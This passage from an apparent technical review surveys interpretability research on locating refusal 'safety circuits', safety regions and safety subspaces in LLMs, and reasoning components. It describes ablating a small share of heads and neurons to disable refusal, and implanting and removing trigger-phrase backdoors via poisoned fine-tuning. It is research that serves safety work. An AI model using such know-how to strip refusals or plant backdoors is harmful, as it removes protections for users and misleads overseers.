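The loss of utility was moderate. Llama's MMLU score fell by 5.5 points, far more than the 0.4-point standard deviation that Yu and colleagues report for the intact model. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the model lost about 12% of its accuracy above chance. Yu and colleagues report that it kept 92.1% of its general capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two MMLU scores. They also report that its GSM8K score fell by 2.9 points, which implies an intact score of 70.5%. But another table lists the intact score as 72.5%, which would make the drop 4.9 points. When Wei and colleagues removed 2.41% of Llama 2's weights, it lost about a third of its accuracy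 above chance, so SafeSeek seems to separate refusal from utility better, though the models and tests differ.

Yu and colleagues don't compare these results with those from removing a random set of components of the same size. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) later made that comparison in *SafeEvo*, on models before safety training, and random removal raised the harmful-response rate much less.

The removed set as a whole is necessary for refusal, but some of its members may not be. In a separate search that used only neurons, counted in both attention and MLP blocks, switching off 0.32% of them raised the harmful-response rate to 96.1% on LLM-LAT and 96.6% on AgentHarm, and MMLU again fell by 5.5 points. So refusal can be broken without removing 31 whole heads. A search that used only heads removed 8.89% of them, but the harmful-response rate reached only about 60% and MMLU fell by 10.4 points.

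Setting units to zero can also mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on a steady signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular capital.

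Some of the units that SafeSeek removes could likewise supply a steady signal that refusal depends on, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A better test would set these units to the values they take on harmless requests instead of to zero. If the model still refused harmful requests, those units could not be where it represents the harm.

### Running the circuit alone

To test sufficiency, Yu and colleagues switched off everything outside the small circuit. In Llama, this left 0.32% of heads, or about three, and 1.38% of neurons. The circuit gave no harmful responses on either dataset, so Yu and colleagues conclude that it is sufficient to enforce safety. The Qwen3-8B circuit was larger, with 0.87% of heads and 9.10% of neurons, and its harmful-response rates were slightly higher than the intact model's.

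A grader can rate gibberish as safe, so a harmful-response rate of zero doesn't mean that the circuit refused. A network with three attention heads left is unlikely to complete any agent task. The intact Llama model fulfilled 7.9% of the AgentHarm requests, so a circuit that reproduced its behaviour would have fulfilled about as many. Yu and colleagues recognise this problem in one of their tests without the straight-through estimator, where an attack's success rate fell to zero. They attribute this to the collapse of the model, which also scored zero on GSM8K.

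Testing the circuit on harmless requests would help to show whether it recognises harm. A safety circuit should refuse a request for bomb-making instructions but not a request for a bread recipe, even if it is too small to write the recipe. Yu and colleagues define the circuit's target behaviour only for harmful requests and report no results for it on harmless ones. A circuit that began every response with "I cannot" would pass their test, even if it contained none of the parts that recognise harm.

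Training the mask may have created some of the refusal behaviour. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that a network could learn new tasks about as well by switching off some of its fixed weights as by adjusting them. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same idea to improve already fine-tuned models. An optimiser with hundreds of thousands of switches and a target of refusing could assemble a refusing network from parts that don't work together that way in normal use. The later *SafeEvo* experiments suggest that this happens to some extent. The circuits that Yu and colleagues isolated there refused every harmful request in a test set, while the intact models refused 16–48%.

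### Backdoors as a comparison

Yu and colleagues also used SafeSeek to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, so that it gave a fixed refusal whenever a request began with a certain nonsense phrase. Removing 0.42% of the neurons then cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero on the kind of data used in training, and to 0.4% on other data.

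Removing the backdoor did less damage to the model than removing ordinary refusal. MMLU fell by 1.6 points and GSM8K by 0.5. In the neuron-only search for the safety circuit, they fell by 5.5 and 5.2, even though slightly fewer neurons were removed. Yu and colleagues implanted two other backdoors, one that made the model answer harmful requests and one that made it misclassify news articles. In both Llama and Qwen3, removing ordinary refusal lowered MMLU accuracy more than removing any of the three backdoors, although the misclassification backdoor in Llama still worked 15–30% of the time afterward.

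The difference is plausible because the model worked normally before a short round of fine-tuning added the backdoor, so few other abilities can depend on it. Refusal comes from much longer training and has to respond to harm in any subject. The backdoor results also suggest that SafeSeek can remove a small, added behaviour with little loss of other abilities, so the method alone probably doesn't explain the larger loss when it removes refusal.

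The backdoor experiment, which also included harmless inputs, provides better evidence of a working circuit than the safety experiment does. When run alone, the backdoor circuit produced the attacker's chosen output on every input with the trigger and on almost none without it.

### How separate the circuit is

Yu and colleagues conclude that safety behaviours rely on circuits "structurally orthogonal to general utility components". For the backdoors, they measure the overlap between the small circuit and the dense remainder that keeps the model's normal abilities. But they never identify a set of utility components to compare with the safety circuit.

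Yu and colleagues' figures suggest that the backdoor circuit lies almost entirely within the remainder, which is the opposite of orthogonality. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the circuit has a sparsity of 98.3%, meaning that it contains about 1.7% of the units. The overlap has a sparsity of 98.30%, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of separation, but it therefore contains 1.70% of the units, or nearly the whole circuit. In Qwen3, the circuit contains about 6.8% of the units and the overlap 6.75%. The Llama figures also imply that the 0.42% of neurons whose removal disabled the backdoor are almost all outside the circuit that can run it alone.

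The safety circuit in Llama has the same problem to a lesser degree. Yu and colleagues use the same name for the units they removed and the circuit they ran alone, but the two sets differ in size. The circuit they ran alone has so few heads that at least 89% of the removed heads must lie outside it. It also has more neurons than they removed, so at least 43% of its neurons must have stayed in the model left after the removal, which fulfilled nearly every harmful request.

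A model can contain more than one circuit that passes both tests. In the GPT-2 task about two named people, Chen and colleagues searched for a second circuit while penalizing the reuse of connections from the first. Each circuit contained about 4% of the model's connections and scored 100% when run alone. When either one was removed, the rest of the model scored about 46%, close to guessing. The two circuits shared only 4.1% of their combined connections.

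Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, raise a related concern about methods that look for circuits after training, including SafeSeek. The model may still carry the behaviour through other pathways, so controlling the circuit doesn't guarantee control of the behaviour. It is also unclear which set of units a developer should freeze to protect the safety circuit. Freezing the units whose removal breaks refusal is the obvious choice, but it would leave most of the heads and neurons they work with free to change. Freezing the circuit that scores as safe on its own would leave at least 28 of the 31 heads in the first set unprotected.

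## Whether safety regions are stable and separate from general ability

Each method so far uses one set of harmful requests to produce one list of parts. Li and colleagues tested whether other requests produce the same list, as their convergence criterion requires. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025, revised 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether the weight changes that make a model safe differ from those that make it useful. Both groups reached largely negative conclusions, but their results are more compatible with a safety region than those conclusions suggest.

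### Four methods and ten datasets

Li and colleagues chose methods that work on parts of different sizes:

- SNIP and Wanda, the scores that Wei and colleagues used, rank single weights. The safety region is the top few percent of each matrix.
- SafeNeuron ranks neurons, here meaning rows or columns of a weight matrix, by how much removing one changes the model's internal representation of a harmful request. A neuron joins the region only if it ranks near the top for every request in the dataset.
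- NLSR uses LoRA to make a model extra safe, simplifies the added matrices, and selects the largest 20% of the numbers in them.
- SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers in the middle of the model.

For SNIP, Wanda, SafeNeuron and NLSR, they took the dataset from the original paper and sampled nine more of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions. Each dataset held 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. They measured how much the ten resulting safety regions overlapped using intersection over union (IoU), the number of parts in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. They then used the same method on a set of harmless Alpaca instructions to find a utility region, subtracted it from each safety region, and measured the overlap again.

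| Method | Models | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after subtracting utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNIP | Llama-2 (7B and 13B), Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | the same four | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| NLSR | Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

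The ranges for SNIP and Wanda also cover several cutoffs, from the top 1% of weights to the top 9% in the Llama models. Subtracting the utility region cut the overlap from 0.62 to 0.16 for SafeNeuron in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Li and colleagues argue that a true safety region would give an overlap of exactly 1, and conclude that these methods find patterns specific to each dataset.

### What an overlap of 0.3 means

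When SNIP selected the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap across ten lists was 0.29, far higher than chance would produce. If two lists each contained a random 1% of a model's weights, a given weight would be on both with probability 0.0001 and on at least one with probability 0.0199, so the expected overlap would be their ratio, about 0.005. With ten random lists, the chance that a given weight is on all of them is 10⁻²⁰, so we should expect no shared weights even in a model with 7 billion.

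Overlap also falls as lists are added, because a new list can shrink the intersection or enlarge the union but never the reverse. For example, suppose two methods each produce lists of 1,000 parts. Method A always lists the same 600 parts and adds 400 others that appear in no other list. Method B fills each list with a random 60% of a pool of 1,667 parts.

| Lists compared | Method A: fixed core of 600 | Method B: no fixed core |
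| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.006 |

With two lists, the methods look identical. With ten, method A scores only 0.13, although its lists agree on 60% of their contents, and method B scores close to zero. Most of the overlaps that Li and colleagues report are well above 0.13. These overlaps rule out a single fixed region that every dataset recovers exactly, but they are what one would expect if the regions shared a large core. NLSR on Mistral is the exception, since its overlap of 0.01 means that any shared core must be very small.

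If ten lists of equal length have an overlap of 0.29, the core of weights that appear on all ten makes up roughly 31% to 80% of each list, depending on how many lists the remaining weights appear on. If each list contains 1% of the model's weights, all ten together cover between 1.1% and 2.8%. A developer who didn't trust any single list could freeze every weight that appears on at least one and still leave at least 97% of the model free to train, but this might not preserve refusal.

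Researchers who study feature selection, the choice of which variables to give a statistical model, have measures that correct for chance. One is Kuncheva's index, which *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes as one of the two most widely accepted, along with IoU. For two lists of k parts out of t, with o parts in common, it is

(o × t − k²) / (k × (t − k))

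Random lists score 0 on average and identical lists score 1. Two lists that each contain 1% of the items and share half their members score 0.49, while their IoU is 0.33. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) also gives credit when two lists contain different but similar features. This matters for networks because two weights may do nearly the same job, and a small change in the data may decide which one is listed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that set overlap is a narrow measure and that other measures could give a fuller picture.

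Random lists are also a weak baseline. SNIP and Wanda both use a weight's size as a factor in its score, and that size is the same for every dataset, so large weights tend to rank high whatever the prompts are about. Ten datasets about cooking would probably also produce lists that overlap far more than chance. This may partly explain Wanda's high overlap, and it is one reason to subtract the utility region before drawing conclusions about safety.

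### Most of the stable part also serves ordinary tasks

At least 88% of the core, meaning the neurons found with every dataset, were also utility neurons. This follows from how much the overlap fell when utility neurons were subtracted. Suppose the ten SafeNeuron regions in Llama-2-7B-Chat contain 100 distinct neurons in total. An overlap of 0.62 means that 62 neurons are in all ten regions and 38 are in only some. After the subtraction, the overlap is 0.16. Even if all 38 of the less stable neurons remained, only about 7 of the 62 could have, because 7 / (7 + 38) is about 0.16.

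The same calculation gives at least 86% for NLSR in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the top 1% of weights on both the safety and utility lists, it gives at least 66% for Wanda and 39% for SNIP. These results support Li and colleagues' view that safety and utility are entangled in these models, and they fit Wei and colleagues' finding that the model needed the top-scoring safety weights for everything. In every case, what was left after the subtraction still overlapped far more than chance would predict. Even the 0.001 for NLSR on Mistral is thousands of times the overlap of ten random lists that each hold 20% of the numbers. So there may be a small core that mainly serves refusal, but these methods list it along with many parts that vary with the dataset.

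### Changing the subject of the requests

Nine of the ten datasets came from one collection and covered nearly the same mix of topics, so they were not ten independent tests. Li and colleagues added the datasets in two orders for SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they started with the original paper's dataset and added the nine samples from the collection one at a time, the last sample lowered the overlap of the utility-free regions by only 3.3%. When they started with the nine samples instead, adding the original dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%. A researcher who had tested only samples from one source would have concluded that the region was nearly stable.

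They then built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, five for SNIP and Wanda (including cybercrime, drugs and violence) and twelve for SafeNeuron. For each pair of datasets, they compared how similar the two were in meaning with how much the regions identified from them overlapped. For SNIP and Wanda, the correlation was between 0.51 and 0.77, so requests on similar subjects tended to produce similar regions. For SafeNeuron, it was only 0.12 to 0.28.

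Five categories give only ten pairs, and the correlations for SNIP in Llama-2-7B-Chat were not statistically significant. The pairs also share categories, so the tests overstate significance. Still, the pattern for Wanda held in both Llama 2 models, which suggests that some of the listed weights help the model process the subject of a request or write about it, and have little to do with refusal itself. SafeNeuron's regions depend less on subject but still do not match, so subject matter cannot be the whole explanation.

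### The layers that could not be located again

SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first proved reliable. That stage compares the model's activations for pairs of requests at each layer. In early layers, the activations for a harmless and a harmful request are about as similar as those for two harmless requests. A gap between these similarities appears in the middle layers and later levels off. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten sets of harmful requests on four models and found the same pattern every time.

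The second stage is meant to find exactly where the safety layers end. It multiplies all the weights in a block of layers by a constant, then counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The block grows one layer at a time. A layer counts as a safety layer if adding it to the block increases refusals, so the safety layers are taken to end where refusals peak.

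The original evaluation code was not available, so Li and colleagues counted refusals in two ways, with keywords and with GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4's judgments closely matched a human check of 100 answers per model. Neither count reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 model. Two further sets of alarming questions gave different boundaries. The peaks were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama 2 and at layers 13, 16 and 28 for Llama 3. The small Phi-3 model required a minimum instead of a peak, and the two new sets gave no clear one.

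These results are consistent if the model represents harm in a stable place while the effect of strengthening a layer depends on the questions. The gap, like a successful probe, shows only that the middle layers carry information about harm, not that refusal depends on those layers. Multiplying every weight in a layer also changes everything else the layer does.

### Projecting updates onto a safety subspace

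Ponkshe and colleagues studied directions of change in a model's weights instead of lists of parts. Several defences are based on the assumption that safety training moves the weights along a few special directions, which together form a safety subspace. If that were true, a developer could fine-tune a model and then delete the part of the change in that subspace, which would protect refusal and keep the new skill.

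They tested five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families. To find a candidate subspace, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned model, the version that the developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests:

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

For each matrix, they used singular value decomposition to order the directions of this change from largest to smallest and kept the top k. If the columns of U are those k directions, the projection matrix is P = UUᵀ. They then fine-tuned the aligned model and split the new change, Δ_T, into two parts:

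part inside the subspace = P Δ_T

part outside the subspace = (I − P) Δ_T

In two dimensions, suppose the candidate direction is (1, 0) and fine-tuning changes a column of weights by (3, 4). The part of the change inside that direction is (3, 0), and the part outside it is (0, 4). The share of "energy" inside is 3² / (3² + 4²), or 36%. Researchers can test what each part does by adding it back to the aligned model without the other.

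In one experiment, they fine-tuned on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, then added back only the part of the resulting change that lay inside the subspace. They measured accuracy on GSM8K after the mathematics training. After the harmful training, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. For comparison, they used random directions in place of the top ones.

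The candidate safety subspace contained the same share of the change from harmful training as of the change from useful training, and no more of either than a random subspace of the same size. A true safety subspace should have contained more of the harmful change. But the changes inside the candidate subspace had larger effects than those inside a random one. In Llama 2 7B, harmful training raised the average harm score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part of that change in the top half of the directions gave a score of 2.61, compared with about 2.1 for a random half. Mathematics training raised accuracy from 20% to 30%, and keeping only the top half gave 26%, compared with 25% for a random half.

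Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a strong effect, and that the directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally. "Equally" is probably too strong, because in Llama 2 7B the top directions added 29 percentage points to the share of the harmful change that survived, but only about 10 to the share of the useful change. The two smaller Qwen models show a similar imbalance, while the largest Qwen model and the 1-billion-parameter Llama do not. The accuracies are rounded to whole percentage points and the tables give no margins of error, so the imbalance is only a hint that the subspace is related to safety.

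### Trying to filter out harmful training

The test closest to a developer's problem used contaminated training data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Training Llama 2 7B on this mixture raised its accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. Ponkshe and colleagues then deleted the part of the resulting change inside the candidate subspace, hoping to remove the harm and keep the gain in mathematics.

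The supposed safety subspace was no better than an arbitrary one for reducing harm without also reducing accuracy. Deleting the top directions lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones did, and it lowered harm at about the same rate. The reverse projection was no more selective. In Llama 2 7B, keeping only the top half of the directions gave 25% accuracy and a harm score of 2.15, and keeping a random half gave almost identical figures.

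They checked whether the result could be misleading. In two Qwen models, general knowledge stayed constant across the projections, so a loss of general ability does not explain the fall in harm scores. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at 3–6%, so the models had not started refusing everything. Projecting one layer at a time did no better, and a Llama model that learned refusal through a different training method showed the same pattern.

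They also tried to isolate safety more cleanly by training base models only on safe answers and taking the subspace from that change. The training barely worked, which weakens this test. The trained Llama 2 7B model had a harm score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the official aligned version. A subspace from a model that still answers most harmful requests may be poor evidence of where a well-trained model encodes refusals.

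### Comparing the directions themselves

The projections test only the subspace that alignment training suggests. To look for any other, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates with a measure they call mode subspace overlap. For each update, they take the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of its energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold these directions as columns, the measure is

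overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions, and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The score is 0 if every direction in one subspace is at right angles to every direction in the other, and 1 if one subspace contains the other. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space score max(k₁, k₂) / d on average, and this baseline can be high. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share at least a line, so random planes score 0.67 on average and even perpendicular planes score 0.5.

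The measure ignores the sign of a change, so alignment training and harmful training would score high if they pushed the model in opposite directions along the same safety axis. They scored above chance, but so did every other pair, and theirs was not the highest score in any layer of any model. The mathematics update and the harmful update usually scored highest. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence of a general learning subspace that is not specific to safety.

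The way these updates were produced may explain part of this. Updates with a common starting point might resemble each other whatever they teach, and the mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings. The alignment update came from the developer's much longer training, which also taught the model to hold conversations and follow instructions.

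The measure could also miss a safety axis that is small but important. Suppose two updates to a model with 4,096 dimensions each have 40 main directions and share exactly one. Their overlap score would be about 0.03, only slightly above the 0.01 expected by chance, even if the shared direction controlled refusal.

The same problem affects their test on activations. They compared activations for two sets of harmful prompts and a set of mathematics problems, and found that the harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set. But a probe can tell two groups of activations apart along a single direction even if the groups span nearly the same space. Cao and colleagues' probes did this reliably with activations from the end of the request, while Ponkshe and colleagues mainly examined those from the last token of the answer.

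They accept that steering methods can find directions that control refusal in a given model, but they claim that these directions don't form a stable subspace that serves safety alone and survives further training. They limit this claim to linear subspaces, so a curved or conditional structure could still separate safety from general ability. None of their models had more than 7 billion parameters.

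### How removing a few parts can still stop refusal

These findings are compatible with the ablation results. Wei and colleagues stopped a Llama 2 model from refusing by removing under 3% of its weights, and Yu and colleagues did the same to newer models by removing a small share of heads and neurons. These ablations show only that refusal depends on the removed parts. Other sets of parts could be just as necessary, testing with other requests could identify other sets, and the removed parts could also have other uses.

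Suppose that 100 neurons detect harm and another 100 start the apology. Removing either group would stop the model refusing. Two research teams could each find a different group and correctly show by ablation that it is necessary for refusal. But each team would be wrong to call its group the safety region, because refusal also depends on the other group.

Yavuz found alternatives of this kind in models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was about an opponent of the main character in *The Lion King*, so the model had to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. When Yavuz gave 12 chosen neurons the values they have when the question is only about who the main character is, the model answered "Simba". Yavuz repeated this with similar questions and tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons each time. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the model's preference, two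 subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak and 4 of the 13 where it was strong, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data.

Different lists of parts can also describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for a copying task in five small models, found with common words, rare words and mixtures of the two. Pairs of circuits overlapped by only 0.37 to 0.79, but a circuit's unusual connections helped almost as much with other kinds of words as with the kind used to find them. In the largest model, the connections shared by all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those shared by most conditions recovered at least 99%. By analogy, the parts that appear in all ten of Li and colleagues'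 regions may be too few to produce refusal, and the parts that appear in most of the regions might work better.

An ablation can remove refusals even if the removed parts also serve other functions. The models that lost their refusals also lost some ordinary accuracy, from a few points to about a third of their margin above chance. This would be expected if refusal depends on a small set of parts and many of them are also used for other tasks.

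Refusal may also depend on very few directions. Wei and colleagues disabled it by changing at most six per matrix, and these were not the largest directions in the alignment update. *When Safety Routing Breaks* estimates how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights and finds that about 8 directions dominate for safety and 11 for utility. In *TRACE* (2026), a small LoRA patch restored refusal even after training had changed every weight. The last two results suggest that a few directions can control refusal, but neither shows that those directions affect only refusal, a claim that Ponkshe and colleagues dispute.

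### Why the regions disagree

Li and colleagues leave open whether a safety region exists. They say refusal may be distributed, with different parts active for different requests. The regions that SNIP and Wanda find depend on the subject of the requests, which supports this. However, the parts that Yu and colleagues found using 100 harmful requests were also necessary for refusing harmful agent tasks, so at least some parts are involved in refusing quite different requests.

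A distributed mechanism may also move during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that many defences wrongly treat the geometry of alignment as static. If the directions that matter for refusal shift as the weights change, a developer who protects the original directions will eventually protect the wrong ones.

Another possible explanation is that other neurons compensate. The removals that ended refusal in over 90% of cases show that no other neurons took over immediately. Compensation during further training is more plausible, because the optimiser has many steps in which to adjust other neurons. This would help explain why freezing safety neurons fails, but not why ten datasets lead to ten different regions in an unchanged model.

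The methods may also be poor. SNIP's overlap was 0.29 and Wanda's was 0.57 on the same model with the same 1% cutoff, while NLSR's ranged from 0.01 to 0.45 depending on the model. Differences between the models alone are unlikely to explain such a wide spread. Scores from 128 examples will be noisy near a cutoff, and using more examples might increase the overlap. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises several of the earlier scores for assuming that all weights vary by the same amount.

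Better scores might not produce a single answer, though. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits in small networks that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits could not substitute for one another, unlike those for the copying task.

To help decide between these explanations, one could use requests about cybercrime to find a region, remove it, and see whether the model still refuses requests about drugs. If removing any one of several regions with little overlap disabled refusal on every subject, their differences would matter little to someone looking for parts to protect. If removing each region disabled refusal only on its own subject, a developer would need to protect a separate region for every kind of harm. Li and colleagues compare the contents of their regions but not the effects of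 removing them, and they leave the link between overlap and actual safety to future work.

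## Locating the components used for reasoning

A developer who wants to protect refusal while improving a model's reasoning also needs to know which parts do the reasoning. These are harder to find than the parts behind refusal. A refusal is usually recognisable from its first few words, so researchers can score a part by its effect on those words. Reasoning has no characteristic output, and it includes tasks as different as algebra, logic puzzles and tracking who has which object. It also depends on other abilities. A model gets the same zero on a word problem whether it misread the question, didn't know how many days a leap year has, or made a multiplication error.

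A fall in a reasoning score after an ablation is weak evidence that the removed components are used for reasoning. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports experiments on two hybrid models, which combine attention with another mechanism for passing information between tokens. Removing a group of components nearly always reduced accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, to 0%. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, mostly fell by less than 6%. This difference doesn't show that all those groups are reasoning components, because a GSM8K answer takes several steps and has to end in the right number, so almost any damage can ruin it, while a damaged model can still score points on a multiple-choice test by guessing.

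### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they study people with brain damage, so they look for a double dissociation, in which losing part A harms task 1 but not task 2, and losing part B harms task 2 but not task 1. If task 1 were just more fragile, losing part B should have harmed it too. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic with nested brackets. A double dissociation would also require a patient who speaks normally but can no longer calculate.

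Li and Kim's ablations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct have roughly this form. Removing the safety-critical units mainly damaged refusal, and removing the utility-critical units mainly damaged accuracy. But their accuracy tests measured general ability, not just reasoning.

### Recall and reasoning in one Qwen model

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) tested for a double dissociation between recalling facts and reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 30 recall prompts asked for facts such as the capital of France. The 30 reasoning prompts included puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

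The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each prompt in all 28 layers, then ranked layers, heads and neurons by how differently they behaved on the two kinds of prompt. About 74% of the attention heads and a third of the MLP neurons showed a statistically significant difference. The researchers then zeroed or replaced the activations of components that responded more strongly to one kind of prompt.

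| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

This is the right pattern, and it is also evidence that the ranking didn't just pick out neurons with unusually large activations. Most models have a few such neurons, and they tend to rank high in any comparison of activations. Zeroing them damages everything the model does, so the damage would have shown up in both columns.

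The experiment is too small to support a general claim. With 30 questions of each kind, a 15% drop is at most four or five questions. The abstract refers to the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the experiments used only one Qwen model, and the conclusion lists the other two families as future work.

The prompts are a bigger problem. One sample reasoning question tells the model that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is on. The question contains the answer, so a head that copies words from the prompt could look like a reasoning head. The olympiad puzzles differ from the recall questions in length and vocabulary as well as in the reasoning they require. When three-quarters of the heads respond differently to two sets of prompts, many are probably responding to differences like these.

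Fartale and colleagues also conclude that early layers handle recall and later ones reasoning. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating an initial retrieval of knowledge from a later adjustment by reasoning. But the layers that Fartale and colleagues found to be consistently specialised don't fit this pattern well. The three reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, and the fifteen recall layers were spread between 3 and 25.

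### Language circuits and other circuits

In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared whole circuits. They distinguished formal ability (getting the form of language right) from functional ability (using language to do something, such as reason or recall a fact), and chose five main tasks for each.

- Formal: making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", using words like "ever" only where grammar allows them, naming the category a thing belongs to, and forming the plural of an invented word.
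- Functional: working out which of two people receives an object, remembering which box holds what, remembering the colours of objects, completing a date range with a later year, and naming a country's capital.

They found a circuit for each task in five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Each example came with an altered version that had a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". They estimated how much each connection between heads and MLP blocks contributed to the difference, then kept the top connections until the circuit reached a faithfulness of 85%:

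faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_altered) / (m_full − m_altered)

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The circuit runs on the original prompt, while everything outside it takes its activations from the altered prompt. If the full model scores 0.8 on the original prompt and −0.8 on the altered one, a circuit that scores 0.56 has a faithfulness of 1.36 / 1.6, or 0.85.

The overlaps gave little support for a separate language region. The median overlap (IoU) was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 both between two functional circuits and between a formal and a functional one. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance, but formal circuits overlapped hardly more with each other than with functional ones. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks. Removing the connections common to all the circuits shrank each circuit by half or more but lowered the median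 overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Hanna and colleagues found a clearer separation when they ran one task's circuit on another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. Between formal and functional tasks, it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks grouped together, including when the circuits were made of whole components or single neurons.

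Even so, a median of 0.14 means that a functional circuit typically recovers only about a seventh of the model's performance on another functional task, so these tasks don't seem to share a common reasoning circuit. The functional tasks are also varied, and only the date-range task counts as formal reasoning. When Hanna and colleagues added simple arithmetic in Llama 3, its circuit did not overlap especially strongly with the date-range circuit, though both tasks involve comparing or combining numbers. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that grammar is separate from other abilities, but almost none that those other abilities share a circuit.

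Kisako and colleagues used a similar method to examine arithmetic more closely in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" was similar to the circuit for the same calculation written in words, but differed from the circuit for spelling out the expression without calculating it. So circuits seem to depend on the operation, not just the input. The circuit for identifying which part of an expression to calculate first could not fully do the arithmetic, and the arithmetic circuit could not fully identify which part to calculate first. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models don't solve these problems step by step as people do. They also warn that a low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits are independent, since a few shared connections may perform much of the computation.

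### A larger test with four kinds of task

The best evidence for separable reasoning components comes from larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and code, the physical reasoning tasks covered questions such as whether an object floats, and the social reasoning tasks covered emotions, beliefs and norms.

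They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between a problem and an altered version by the gradient of the answer with respect to that activation. For each task, they replaced the activations of the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons with those from the altered problem and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of other kinds |
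| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The damage runs in every direction, so fragility can't explain it. The neurons came from one task and the damage appeared on another, which is stronger evidence than showing that a circuit is necessary for the task used to find it. The pattern held in all six models and fits Li and Subramani's finding that single neurons are more task-specific than heads and MLP blocks.

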